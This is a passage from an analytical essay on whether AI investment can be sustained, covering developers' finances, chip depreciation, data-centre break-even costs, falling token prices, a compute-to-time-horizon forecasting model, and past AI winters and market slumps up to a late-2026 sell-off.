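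Anthropic has enough money to cover a bad year or two. It held $132 billion in September and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that at the end of June the company still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. He considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks it may make a profit for another quarter or two and then start losing money again as its spending rises.

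OpenAI will find it harder to pay for its computing power out of revenue. In 2025 it told investors that revenue could reach $200 billion in 2030. If revenue grows steadily to that level from $35 billion in 2026, OpenAI will take in about $470 billion from 2027 through 2030. Its computing commitments by the end of the decade are about $750 billion, so it could meet its 2030 target and still fall about $280 billion short, before paying any other costs. Unless some contracts run past 2030 or OpenAI renegotiates them, it will need much more money from investors, who have become less eager. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that OpenAI recently cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

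### What the hyperscalers spend and what they report

In their latest quarter, the five biggest hyperscalers spent $1.16 on property and equipment for every dollar of cash their operations generated, before paying any dividends. The gap differs between companies. The economist Christopher Low said in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) that Amazon's cloud business was strong in the third quarter but its retail revenue was weak, so it will need more debt to keep building.

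Reported profits look healthier than cash flow because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years the owner expects to use it, a yearly charge called depreciation. Suppose a company pays $60 billion for chips. The company spends the same cash whatever lifespan it assumes, but depreciation lowers its profits by $10 billion a year if it expects the chips to last six years and by $20 billion a year if it expects three.

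The assumed life of a server is partly a matter of judgment, and companies have moved in opposite directions. In 2023 Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six. In 2025 Amazon shortened it for some of its servers from six years to five, because AI technology was developing so quickly. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming lives that were too long. Defenders of the longer lives reply that a chip too slow for training a new model can still be used to answer customers' questions for years. Both sides can be right, because a chip that still works may earn much less than it did when new.

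### What a one-gigawatt data centre has to earn

Whether revenue can pay for the computing power depends heavily on how long the chips last, as a rough calculation shows. In late 2025 OpenAI planned about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of around $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt. The assumed split is $33 billion for chips and the equipment around them, and $14 billion for a building, cooling and grid connection that last 20 years.

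The owner borrows the whole sum at 8.5%, roughly the yield that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's riskier debt. The yearly payment that repays a loan with interest over *n* years is

payment = cost × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

where *r* is the interest rate. For chips that last six years, this is $33 billion × 0.085 / (1 − 1.085^(−6)), or $7.2 billion. A one-gigawatt site that runs at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $0.7 billion at 8 cents each. Allow another $1 billion for staff, repairs and insurance.

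| Yearly cost | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | $12.9 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Building and grid connection | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Revenue needed to break even | $16.1 billion | $10.4 billion |

Halving the life of the chips would add $5.7 billion a year to the revenue the owner needs. No other assumption matters nearly as much. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.7 billion, and a company that could borrow at 5% would save about $1.1 billion in either case.

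An AI developer would have to pay this rent on top of its other costs. If it spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $18 billion a year for every gigawatt with six-year chips, or $28 billion with three-year chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and a revenue run rate of $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. That would just about have covered the rent in the six-year case, with nothing left for salaries. Some of OpenAI's capacity was probably older and cheaper than a new site, so its position may have been a little better.

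The table also assumes that chips earn the same amount every year, but in practice newer chips compete with them. Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI. That is an improvement of about 1.49-fold a year over nine years, the same rate as for recent purchases. If rents for old chips fall that fast, chips that last six years must earn $14.5 billion in their first year and will earn only $2 billion in their sixth. The whole site must then earn about $17.6 billion in its first year, compared with $21.1 billion if the chips last three years.

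When rents fall quickly, a long working life helps less than the table suggests, because the owner has to make most of the money early. A shortage keeps rents high. Anthropic was willing to pay extra for short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests that owners of existing chips could still charge high rents. An owner who borrowed on the assumption that those rents would last would struggle to repay the loan if enough new data centres opened to end the shortage.

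### Whether investors are paying for low prices

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. Prices may be low because models have become cheaper to run, or because investors are covering part of the cost. If investors are covering it, today's demand is weak evidence of what customers would pay once those investors want their money back.

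In *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 study, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score across five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted the number of tokens a model used as well as the price of each token, so a model with cheap tokens did not look cheap if it needed thousands of them.

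In one example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly in early 2025, at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Few customers save that much, because few switch to the cheapest suitable model every time a new one appears. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline in cost, of five- to tenfold a year, on a similar range of tests.

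A subsidy alone can't explain a price decline that continues at this rate for long. A price that falls 13-fold each year is about 2,200 times lower after three years. If a developer began by charging what its model cost to run and ended by charging a tenth of the running cost at that time, the subsidy would account for a tenfold fall, and the remaining 220-fold fall would need another explanation.

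Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a better check. Several hosting companies sell access to the same model, and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. A host that charges much more than its running costs will lose customers to the others, so its price should be close to cost. Gundlach's group used such prices to estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, not counting cheaper hardware. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives a price fall of about 4.5-fold a year that doesn't depend on money from investors in OpenAI or Anthropic.

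That is close to the lower end of the group's range for all models, but it leaves a factor of nearly three a year in Epoch AI's figure unexplained. Profit margins may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI found that the cost of a newly reached score fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. It suggests, but did not test, that the first developer to offer a new ability can charge a premium until its rivals catch up, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains. Developers may also have trained cheap models specifically for the tests, or sold them at a loss.

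In March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that one day's use of its models would have cost $87,072 if it had rented the chips at $2 an hour each. The same use would have brought in $562,027 if every customer had paid the full price for its reasoning model. Its actual income was much lower because many people used the models free or at a discount, but the full price was more than six times the cost of running the models, even though it was low by American standards.

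These comparisons cover only the cost of running a model. The developer of each open model paid to train it and then gave it away, so a host's price can cover the running cost while the developer loses money. Some hosts may also be spending their investors' money to attract customers.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $7 billion more than its entire computing bill, including training, so on average it can't be selling its models for less than they cost to run. It may still lose money on heavy users who pay a fixed subscription fee, or its suppliers may be undercharging it. The case for a subsidy is stronger at OpenAI, which serves many people for free. Leaked Microsoft figures, published by the commentator Ed Zitron, suggested that running OpenAI's models cost more than OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025. Later figures may be better, since business customers now supply over half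 of its revenue.

### Cheaper answers and dearer tasks

Customers want finished work, and the price of a finished task can fall even when the price of each attempt rises. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, each finished task costs $4 on average. A newer model that costs $3 an attempt and succeeds nine times in ten lowers that average to $3.33.

The cost can also rise when customers attempt bigger jobs, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times to complete one assignment. The research firm Gartner expects the computing cost of an agent's work on one process to rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. A developer benefits if customers think the bigger jobs are worth paying for. Otherwise, it has to sell roughly 13 times as many of the old answers each year to keep its revenue steady.

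Falling prices threaten data-centre owners less than the 13-fold figure suggests. When engineers find a way to run a model with a third of the computing, the method usually works on old chips as well as new ones. The price of each answer can then fall by two-thirds and a chip can still earn as much as before, provided customers buy three times as many answers from it. Only the part of the price decline that comes from better chips or thinner margins reduces what an existing chip can earn.

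### How solid the demand is

Anthropic wrote in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Companies have an incentive to say this before selling shares, but Anthropic also spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, which would make little sense if it had capacity to spare. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with it rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Financial Express. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so the customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much in total, including those who cut back or left.

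Cloud growth supports the same interpretation. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet reported strong cloud results in October. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to its president, Greg Brockman. The analyst Dan Ives expects AI revenue to begin to justify the spending in 2027.

A cloud company's revenue depends on its customers' ability to pay, though, and some of the largest customers are AI developers. OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, or about 11% of the total, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). OpenAI earned the same amount from all its own customers in those three months, so it also needed investors' money to pay Microsoft and its other suppliers. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. Sales to OpenAI count towards cloud growth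 just as sales to a profitable bank or retailer do, but they depend partly on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Some customers may also be using Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice and will lose those sales if it succeeds. Its filing does not give the amount of revenue involved.

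The evidence that ordinary businesses profit from AI is weaker than the evidence that they spend on it. In June 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that eight in ten companies using AI had seen no substantial gain in profits, and researchers at MIT reached similar conclusions. Those findings predate the coding agents that brought in much of Anthropic's growth, so they can't show what customers get for their money now. Ives said in November 2026 that software companies were still slow to turn AI projects into revenue. Businesses often spend on a new technology for several years before they reorganise their work enough to profit from it, as they did with electric motors and computers, and AI developers need them to keep paying during that time.

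Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop buying at short notice. But under its own contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth about $250 billion, Anthropic must pay for computing power "regardless of actual usage".

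## What a fall in investment would do to progress

Contracts like these would keep computing power flowing to developers for a while after investors lost interest in AI. Later, developers would get less new compute than they had planned for, and their models would probably improve more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of this slowdown by linking the compute that a developer spends on research and training to METR's 50% time horizon. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

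### From compute to time horizon

The model begins by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the developer's methods. *F* can be any smooth function at this stage. A further equation describes where better methods come from:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute the developer uses for experiments. A larger *λ* means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger *β* means improvements get harder to find more quickly as methods get better. Researchers don't appear in the equation because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments holds up progress more than a shortage of people.

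Dividing both sides by *A* shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles down. Whenever methods improve too fast, *A*^*β* outgrows *E*^*λ* and the rate falls, and whenever they improve too slowly, it rises. It stops changing when *A*^*β* and *E*^*λ* grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

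Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of each quantity. By one estimate, *λ*/*β* is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so methods improve nearly as fast as experimental compute grows.

Effective compute grows at the combined rate of *A* and *C*. Let *ε* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the developer's R&D compute, then

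growth rate of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so the multiplier between them must have been steady too. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that *F* is probably a power law, like the scaling laws for loss, and assume that it will stay one. They estimate *ε* at 0.454, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which implies a similar multiplier of about 1.

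Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did over those years, and compute growth then halves. Each doubling now takes 14 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks takes

log 167 / log 2 ≈ 7.4 doublings

That is 52 months at the old pace and 103 months at the new one, or more than eight and a half years.

Adding human researchers to the model changes this result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and the same progress takes about 94 months. A company that had to slow its spending on chips would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the figure back towards 103 months.

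### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *F* is a power law, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for any set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

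Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (*R*² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, using the formula of Hoffmann's group. This raised the *R*² to 0.949.

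The fit is good, but it tests only half of the model. Methods are the same within each family, so the data can't show whether better methods depend on experimental compute. The model assumes they do. If methods instead kept improving at their old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, and going from one-hour to one-month tasks would take about 68 months instead of 103. The true figure is probably nearer 103, given how much of their compute developers spend on experiments, but nobody has measured how much research would slow without those experiments.

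### The forecast under OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data to make a forecast. They added the company's projections to 2030, which the press had reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. For the years after 2030, the researchers assumed that growth would continue at the last projected rate.

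| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if the line keeps flattening | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The last row uses a curve that fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line. If that curve is right, each further gain needs more compute than the one before, so the main forecast understates the delays.

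These delays could happen without a crash, because they follow from a plan in which OpenAI's spending rises every year, but less steeply. OpenAI has since enlarged that plan, raising the compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If OpenAI had twice the planned compute in every year, its models' horizons would be about twice as long throughout, and it would reach each milestone earlier by the time one doubling takes, but growth would still slow after 2028. The company may also have to scale back. After the November elections, it discussed revising how much capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

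### Whether the recent acceleration fits

METR's horizon has lately doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. If the multiplier were about 1, a leading developer's R&D compute should also have grown about eightfold a year, but the available figures are much lower. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew somewhat faster because newer chips were more efficient. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and growth in quarterly chip sales slowed after 2023 while the horizon's growth sped up.

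Global chip sales are a poor stand-in for one laboratory's R&D compute, though, because they include chips that serve customers and chips that other companies own. If a laboratory's total capacity grows fourfold in a year and it raises the share it uses for R&D from 40% to 80%, its R&D compute grows eightfold. The share can't double again from 80%, so such a shift could explain a burst of progress but not a lasting change of pace.

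The more likely explanation is that reasoning training made each unit of compute more productive. The model doesn't account for such a large discovery that took so little compute, which counts against strict proportionality. The effect of a downturn depends on whether the benefit is permanent. If every extra unit of compute now produces more progress than before, halving compute growth would still halve the pace, and the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks would then take 59 months instead of 30. If the acceleration came from ideas that needed little compute, developers could keep finding such ideas on a smaller budget, and progress would slow less.

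### Whether AI researchers could make up for lost compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave out one way that progress might continue without more investment, which is for AI systems to do AI research well enough to keep improving themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group that includes Whitfill, estimated whether this loop is strong enough. They asked when progress would speed up by itself, with human staff and training compute held constant. That happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

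- the return on research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI;
- the number of ECI points gained when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient (a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm).

They put the return on research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. They used Epoch AI's data to put the last quantity at about 6.5 ECI points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

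Their estimate of the actual increase is about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 ECI points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, which gives the 9%. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so an improvement in methods leads to a further improvement about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total levels off at about two and a half times the original improvement. A loop of this strength magnifies what compute and staff contribute but can't replace them, and it would also magnify the damage if their growth slowed.

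The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which reflects people's own impressions of their work, is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest ECI points have probably helped research more than the earlier ones. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a large acceleration.

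Even a stronger feedback loop would need chips, because AI agents that do research run on the same computers that could run experiments or train the next model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer whose supply of chips stopped growing would have to decide whether to run more agents at the expense of experiments. The agents may also improve mainly at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, while improving other abilities requires more data or larger training runs.

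The loop from better models to bigger budgets is more fragile. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue, so this loop could break if investors lost confidence, even while the models were still improving.

### Slower growth and an actual fall

Compute can keep growing even when spending on chips falls, because old chips keep working. If the global stock of compute grew from 100 units to 330 in the past year, buyers added 230. Suppose the same money buys 49% more compute next year and nobody retires any old chips.

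| Spending on chips next year | Growth in the stock of compute | Horizon doubling time, if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.2-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Stays flat | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| Falls 21% | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| Falls 50% | 1.5-fold | 20 months |

A 21% fall in chip spending is enough to halve the growth rate of compute. Even flat spending would be a serious slowdown for an industry that has been roughly doubling its spending every year. If spending stayed flat for several years, compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips improved. The horizon would then double about every 21 months, which would still be fast by the standards of most technologies.

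A developer that went bankrupt or lost a large contract could have less compute than before, which would be worse. Suppose its R&D compute halves and it trains a new model from scratch with half the usual amount. The new model will match the old one only once methods are twice as efficient, and the developer now has half as much compute for the experiments that improve them. If methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year, and *β* is 1, catching up would take about 18 months. A sensible developer would avoid some of this delay by continuing to train its best existing model, or by applying discoveries it had made before the cut but not yet used.

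### How long a funding cut takes to reach the models

A fall in investment would affect computing power only after a long delay, because money takes a long time to turn into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates this delay at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Approximate investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
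| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Training and testing a model on the new chips can add most of another year. If a company cancelled a very large site at the end of 2026, the site would probably have opened around the end of 2028, and the first model trained there would have appeared in 2029. Analysts of the November elections expect a similar lag. *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater* (Kollmann, 2026) reports that UBS thinks construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity the United States was due to add in 2028.

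These delays also make investors more cautious. They prefer to pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that these longer waits alone could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It added that the effect could be smaller, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

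A cut can take effect sooner if a project is unfinished or a contract can be cancelled. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British company building a data centre in West Virginia. It could cancel if Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its delivery date, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The same article reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. Companies halted an estimated $64 billion of planned data-centre investment in the third quarter alone, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Many of these projects lacked power or permits rather than money, so the totals overstate how far investors had pulled back, though the effect on compute is the same.

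Developers can also save money immediately by giving up short-term rentals, running fewer experiments or hiring fewer people. A company would do this only if it were short of cash, which the largest developers are not yet. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors more time to join its latest funding round and moved its planned stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. But OpenAI had more than $130 billion in hand at the end of September, several times what the round would bring in. Its current trouble raising money may affect the data centres it orders for 2028 or 2029 more than the models it releases next year.

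### What could soften the blow

After a crash, developers that still had money could rent or buy computing power cheaply. If a developer's budget fell by half and rents fell by 60%, it could afford 25% more compute than before. The industry as a whole couldn't gain compute this way, because lower prices don't add to the supply of chips, but the horizon trend follows the best model rather than the average one. A survivor that took over the chips of a failed rival of equal size would double its R&D compute. On the model's figures, that is worth about one doubling of the horizon, or seven months of progress at the old pace. The survivor would then depend on new chips again, and the acquired chips would age much faster than the fibre left behind by the telecom bust.

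Developers could also move compute from customers to research. Anthropic spent about two-thirds as much on serving users in 2025 as on R&D compute, so moving half of that to research would have increased R&D compute by a third. This would be costly once investors have stopped paying, because those users bring in the revenue. OpenAI could do it more easily, because it serves hundreds of millions of people for free.

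Moving compute within the research budget is easier. If a developer raised final training runs from a tenth of its R&D compute (OpenAI's share in 2024) to a fifth, it could double the compute for its next model and still keep 89% of its experiments. With *ε* at 0.454, the model's horizon would be about 37% longer. Epoch AI expected that developers could use this shift to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years, even after their total compute began to grow more slowly. Scores might therefore look healthy well into a downturn, even though developers were running fewer experiments and so finding fewer better methods for later models.

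If investment fell, rich companies could carry on where weaker ones had to stop. Bond investors already treat the two differently. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* relays a Reuters analysis of the extra interest investors demand over safe bonds and how it changed over three months in late 2026.

| Borrower | Median rise in extra interest, percentage points |
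|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

On a one-gigawatt site that costs $47 billion and is paid for entirely with debt, the increase would cost one of the four giants about $70 million a year and a borrower in CoreWeave's position $2.6 billion a year. CoreWeave plans to avoid that cost through 2027 by borrowing against its Nvidia chips at 7–7.5%, which works only as long as lenders trust the chips to hold their value. Google could keep training its own models through a slump, and Amazon or Microsoft could buy a larger stake in a struggling developer. But their shareholders might prefer that they cut spending too. Shares in Amazon and Microsoft each jumped 6% on the day after the November elections, when investors hoped that building restrictions would force the companies to spend less.

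Governments could replace private investors if they saw AI as a matter of national security. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to pay for chips and shorten construction times. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their spending to half of what they plan for 2026, a government would have to spend about $365 billion a year to keep the total flat.

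## What happened to AI progress when markets fell

The three views lead to different forecasts of what happens to AI when money becomes scarce. Few of their supporters have written these forecasts down, so the ones in this table are inferred from their arguments. They assume that markets fall far enough, and for long enough, to leave AI companies with less to spend. The bubble column follows Servaas Storm, who expects both scaling and finance to fail.

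| Measure | Period | Measured inputs drive progress | AI investment is a bubble | A boom pays for a real technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | At once | Rise on trend | Level off, whatever the market does | Rise on trend |
| | 1–3 years later | Rise on trend | Stay nearly flat | Rise more slowly |
| Pretraining loss | At once | Falls on trend | Falls very little | Falls on trend |
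| | 1–3 years later | Falls on trend | Falls very little | Falls more slowly |
| Compute purchases | At once | Hardly change | Weak borrowers cancel orders | Old orders go ahead, but companies place fewer new ones |
| | 1–3 years later | Grow fast, because sales pay for them | Collapse | Stay flat or fall until sales catch up |
| Revenue | At once | Grows fast | Stalls | Grows fast |
| | 1–3 years later | Covers the cost of new compute | Falls as customers that relied on investors disappear | Grows, but covers only part of the planned compute |

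The first and third views agree about scores, loss and revenue in the early months, but later differ on whether AI companies can pay for more compute out of their own sales. Jared Bernstein also talks about a bubble, but his position fits the last column better than Storm's.

### The AI winters

AI researchers call two earlier periods of scarce funding "AI winters". The first began in the early 1970s, when governments paid for most of the research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that programs that solved toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows explosively with the size of the problem. A program that considers ten options at each step must search 100,000 sequences for a five-step plan and 10²⁰ for a 20-step plan. The council then withdrew support from AI research at most British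 universities.

In 1969, the US Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military purpose. DARPA, the department's research agency, became less willing to fund open-ended work on AI. It let its speech-recognition programme end in 1976, although Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system had met the target of understanding speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

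The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, which applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, and expensive computers called Lisp machines to run them. Buyers found that the rules were costly to update and failed on unusual cases. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, largely because ordinary workstations could do the same job for less. DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards.

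Researchers kept working on the methods behind today's systems. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research lab, used it to train a network to read handwritten zip codes. Training used 7,291 examples and took three days on one workstation, which the company could easily afford.

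Researchers also kept getting faster computers, because offices and households paid for better chips to be developed. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s to around 2010. That period includes both AI winters, although the dataset has too few early systems to rule out a temporary slowdown.

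This history gives little reason to expect AI to get through a funding cut as easily now. AI companies and their cloud suppliers buy most of the fastest chips themselves, and no larger industry is ready to replace them as buyers. In past AI winters, funders withdrew partly because the results had disappointed them, so slow progress during those periods can't be blamed entirely on the lack of money.

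### The technology slump of 2022

The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell 33% in 2022 as the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4%. Nvidia lost half its value and Meta nearly two-thirds. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and spent the following months testing it. It released ChatGPT in November, four weeks before the Nasdaq reached its low.

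OpenAI did not depend on the stock market in 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and had already built the computers OpenAI used for training. In January 2023, within a month of the Nasdaq's low, Microsoft agreed to invest more, with newspapers reporting a figure of $10 billion. Share prices had fallen mainly because of rising interest rates, and the slump did not cut off funding for frontier training runs.

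The fall in markets did restrain the large technology companies. In October 2022 Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $34–39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. It spent $28 billion in the end. Meta attributed some of the savings to a cheaper data-centre design, but it had also come under heavy pressure from shareholders.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put roughly $150 billion into capital investment in each of 2022 and 2023. AI got a much larger share in 2023 because the companies spent less on warehouses and ordinary servers. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $15 billion in its fiscal year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year. AI spending could triple while the total stayed flat because it was then a small part of these budgets. In 2026 it makes up most of them, so a flat total would mean roughly flat spending on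 AI.

### Nvidia's fall in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests and that anyone could download. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that run cost $5.6 million, not counting staff, earlier experiments or R1's own training. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then a one-day record.

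Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. An advance in AI had therefore lowered the price of AI shares, and anyone who used Nvidia's share price to measure progress would have mistaken that week's advance for a setback.

Supporters of scaling could see R1 as one more gain in efficiency, but Storm cites cheap Chinese models as a reason American companies will never earn enough. Chip buyers sided with the first interpretation. Within two weeks Google and Amazon announced capital spending plans for 2025 of about $75 billion and $100 billion, and the big four spent more than $400 billion that year. Nvidia's shares hit a record in June. The January fall did not lead to a funding cut, so it can't show what such a cut would do.

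### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite set its latest record on 6 October 2026, and selling began soon afterwards. CNA (2026) attributes the selling partly to concern that companies were issuing large amounts of debt to pay for data centres, which makes markets more fragile.

The first big falls came with the third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, as Kitson reports. Its search revenue had grown 12% over the year, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest firms on the exchange, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock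 market*, attributes this partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, after several of their candidates had promised limits on data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day in about 19 months, according to Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026). Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive a week later. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.28%, which erased its remaining gains for the year. By then the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, The Standard reports.

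Anthropic sold shares to the public during this period at $83 each, in the largest offering ever. On 25 November, the fifth day of trading, the price touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price.

Companies that rent out computing or carry heavy debts had generally fallen furthest by late November.

| Shares | Fall from 2026 high |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 17% |
| Broadcom | 41% |
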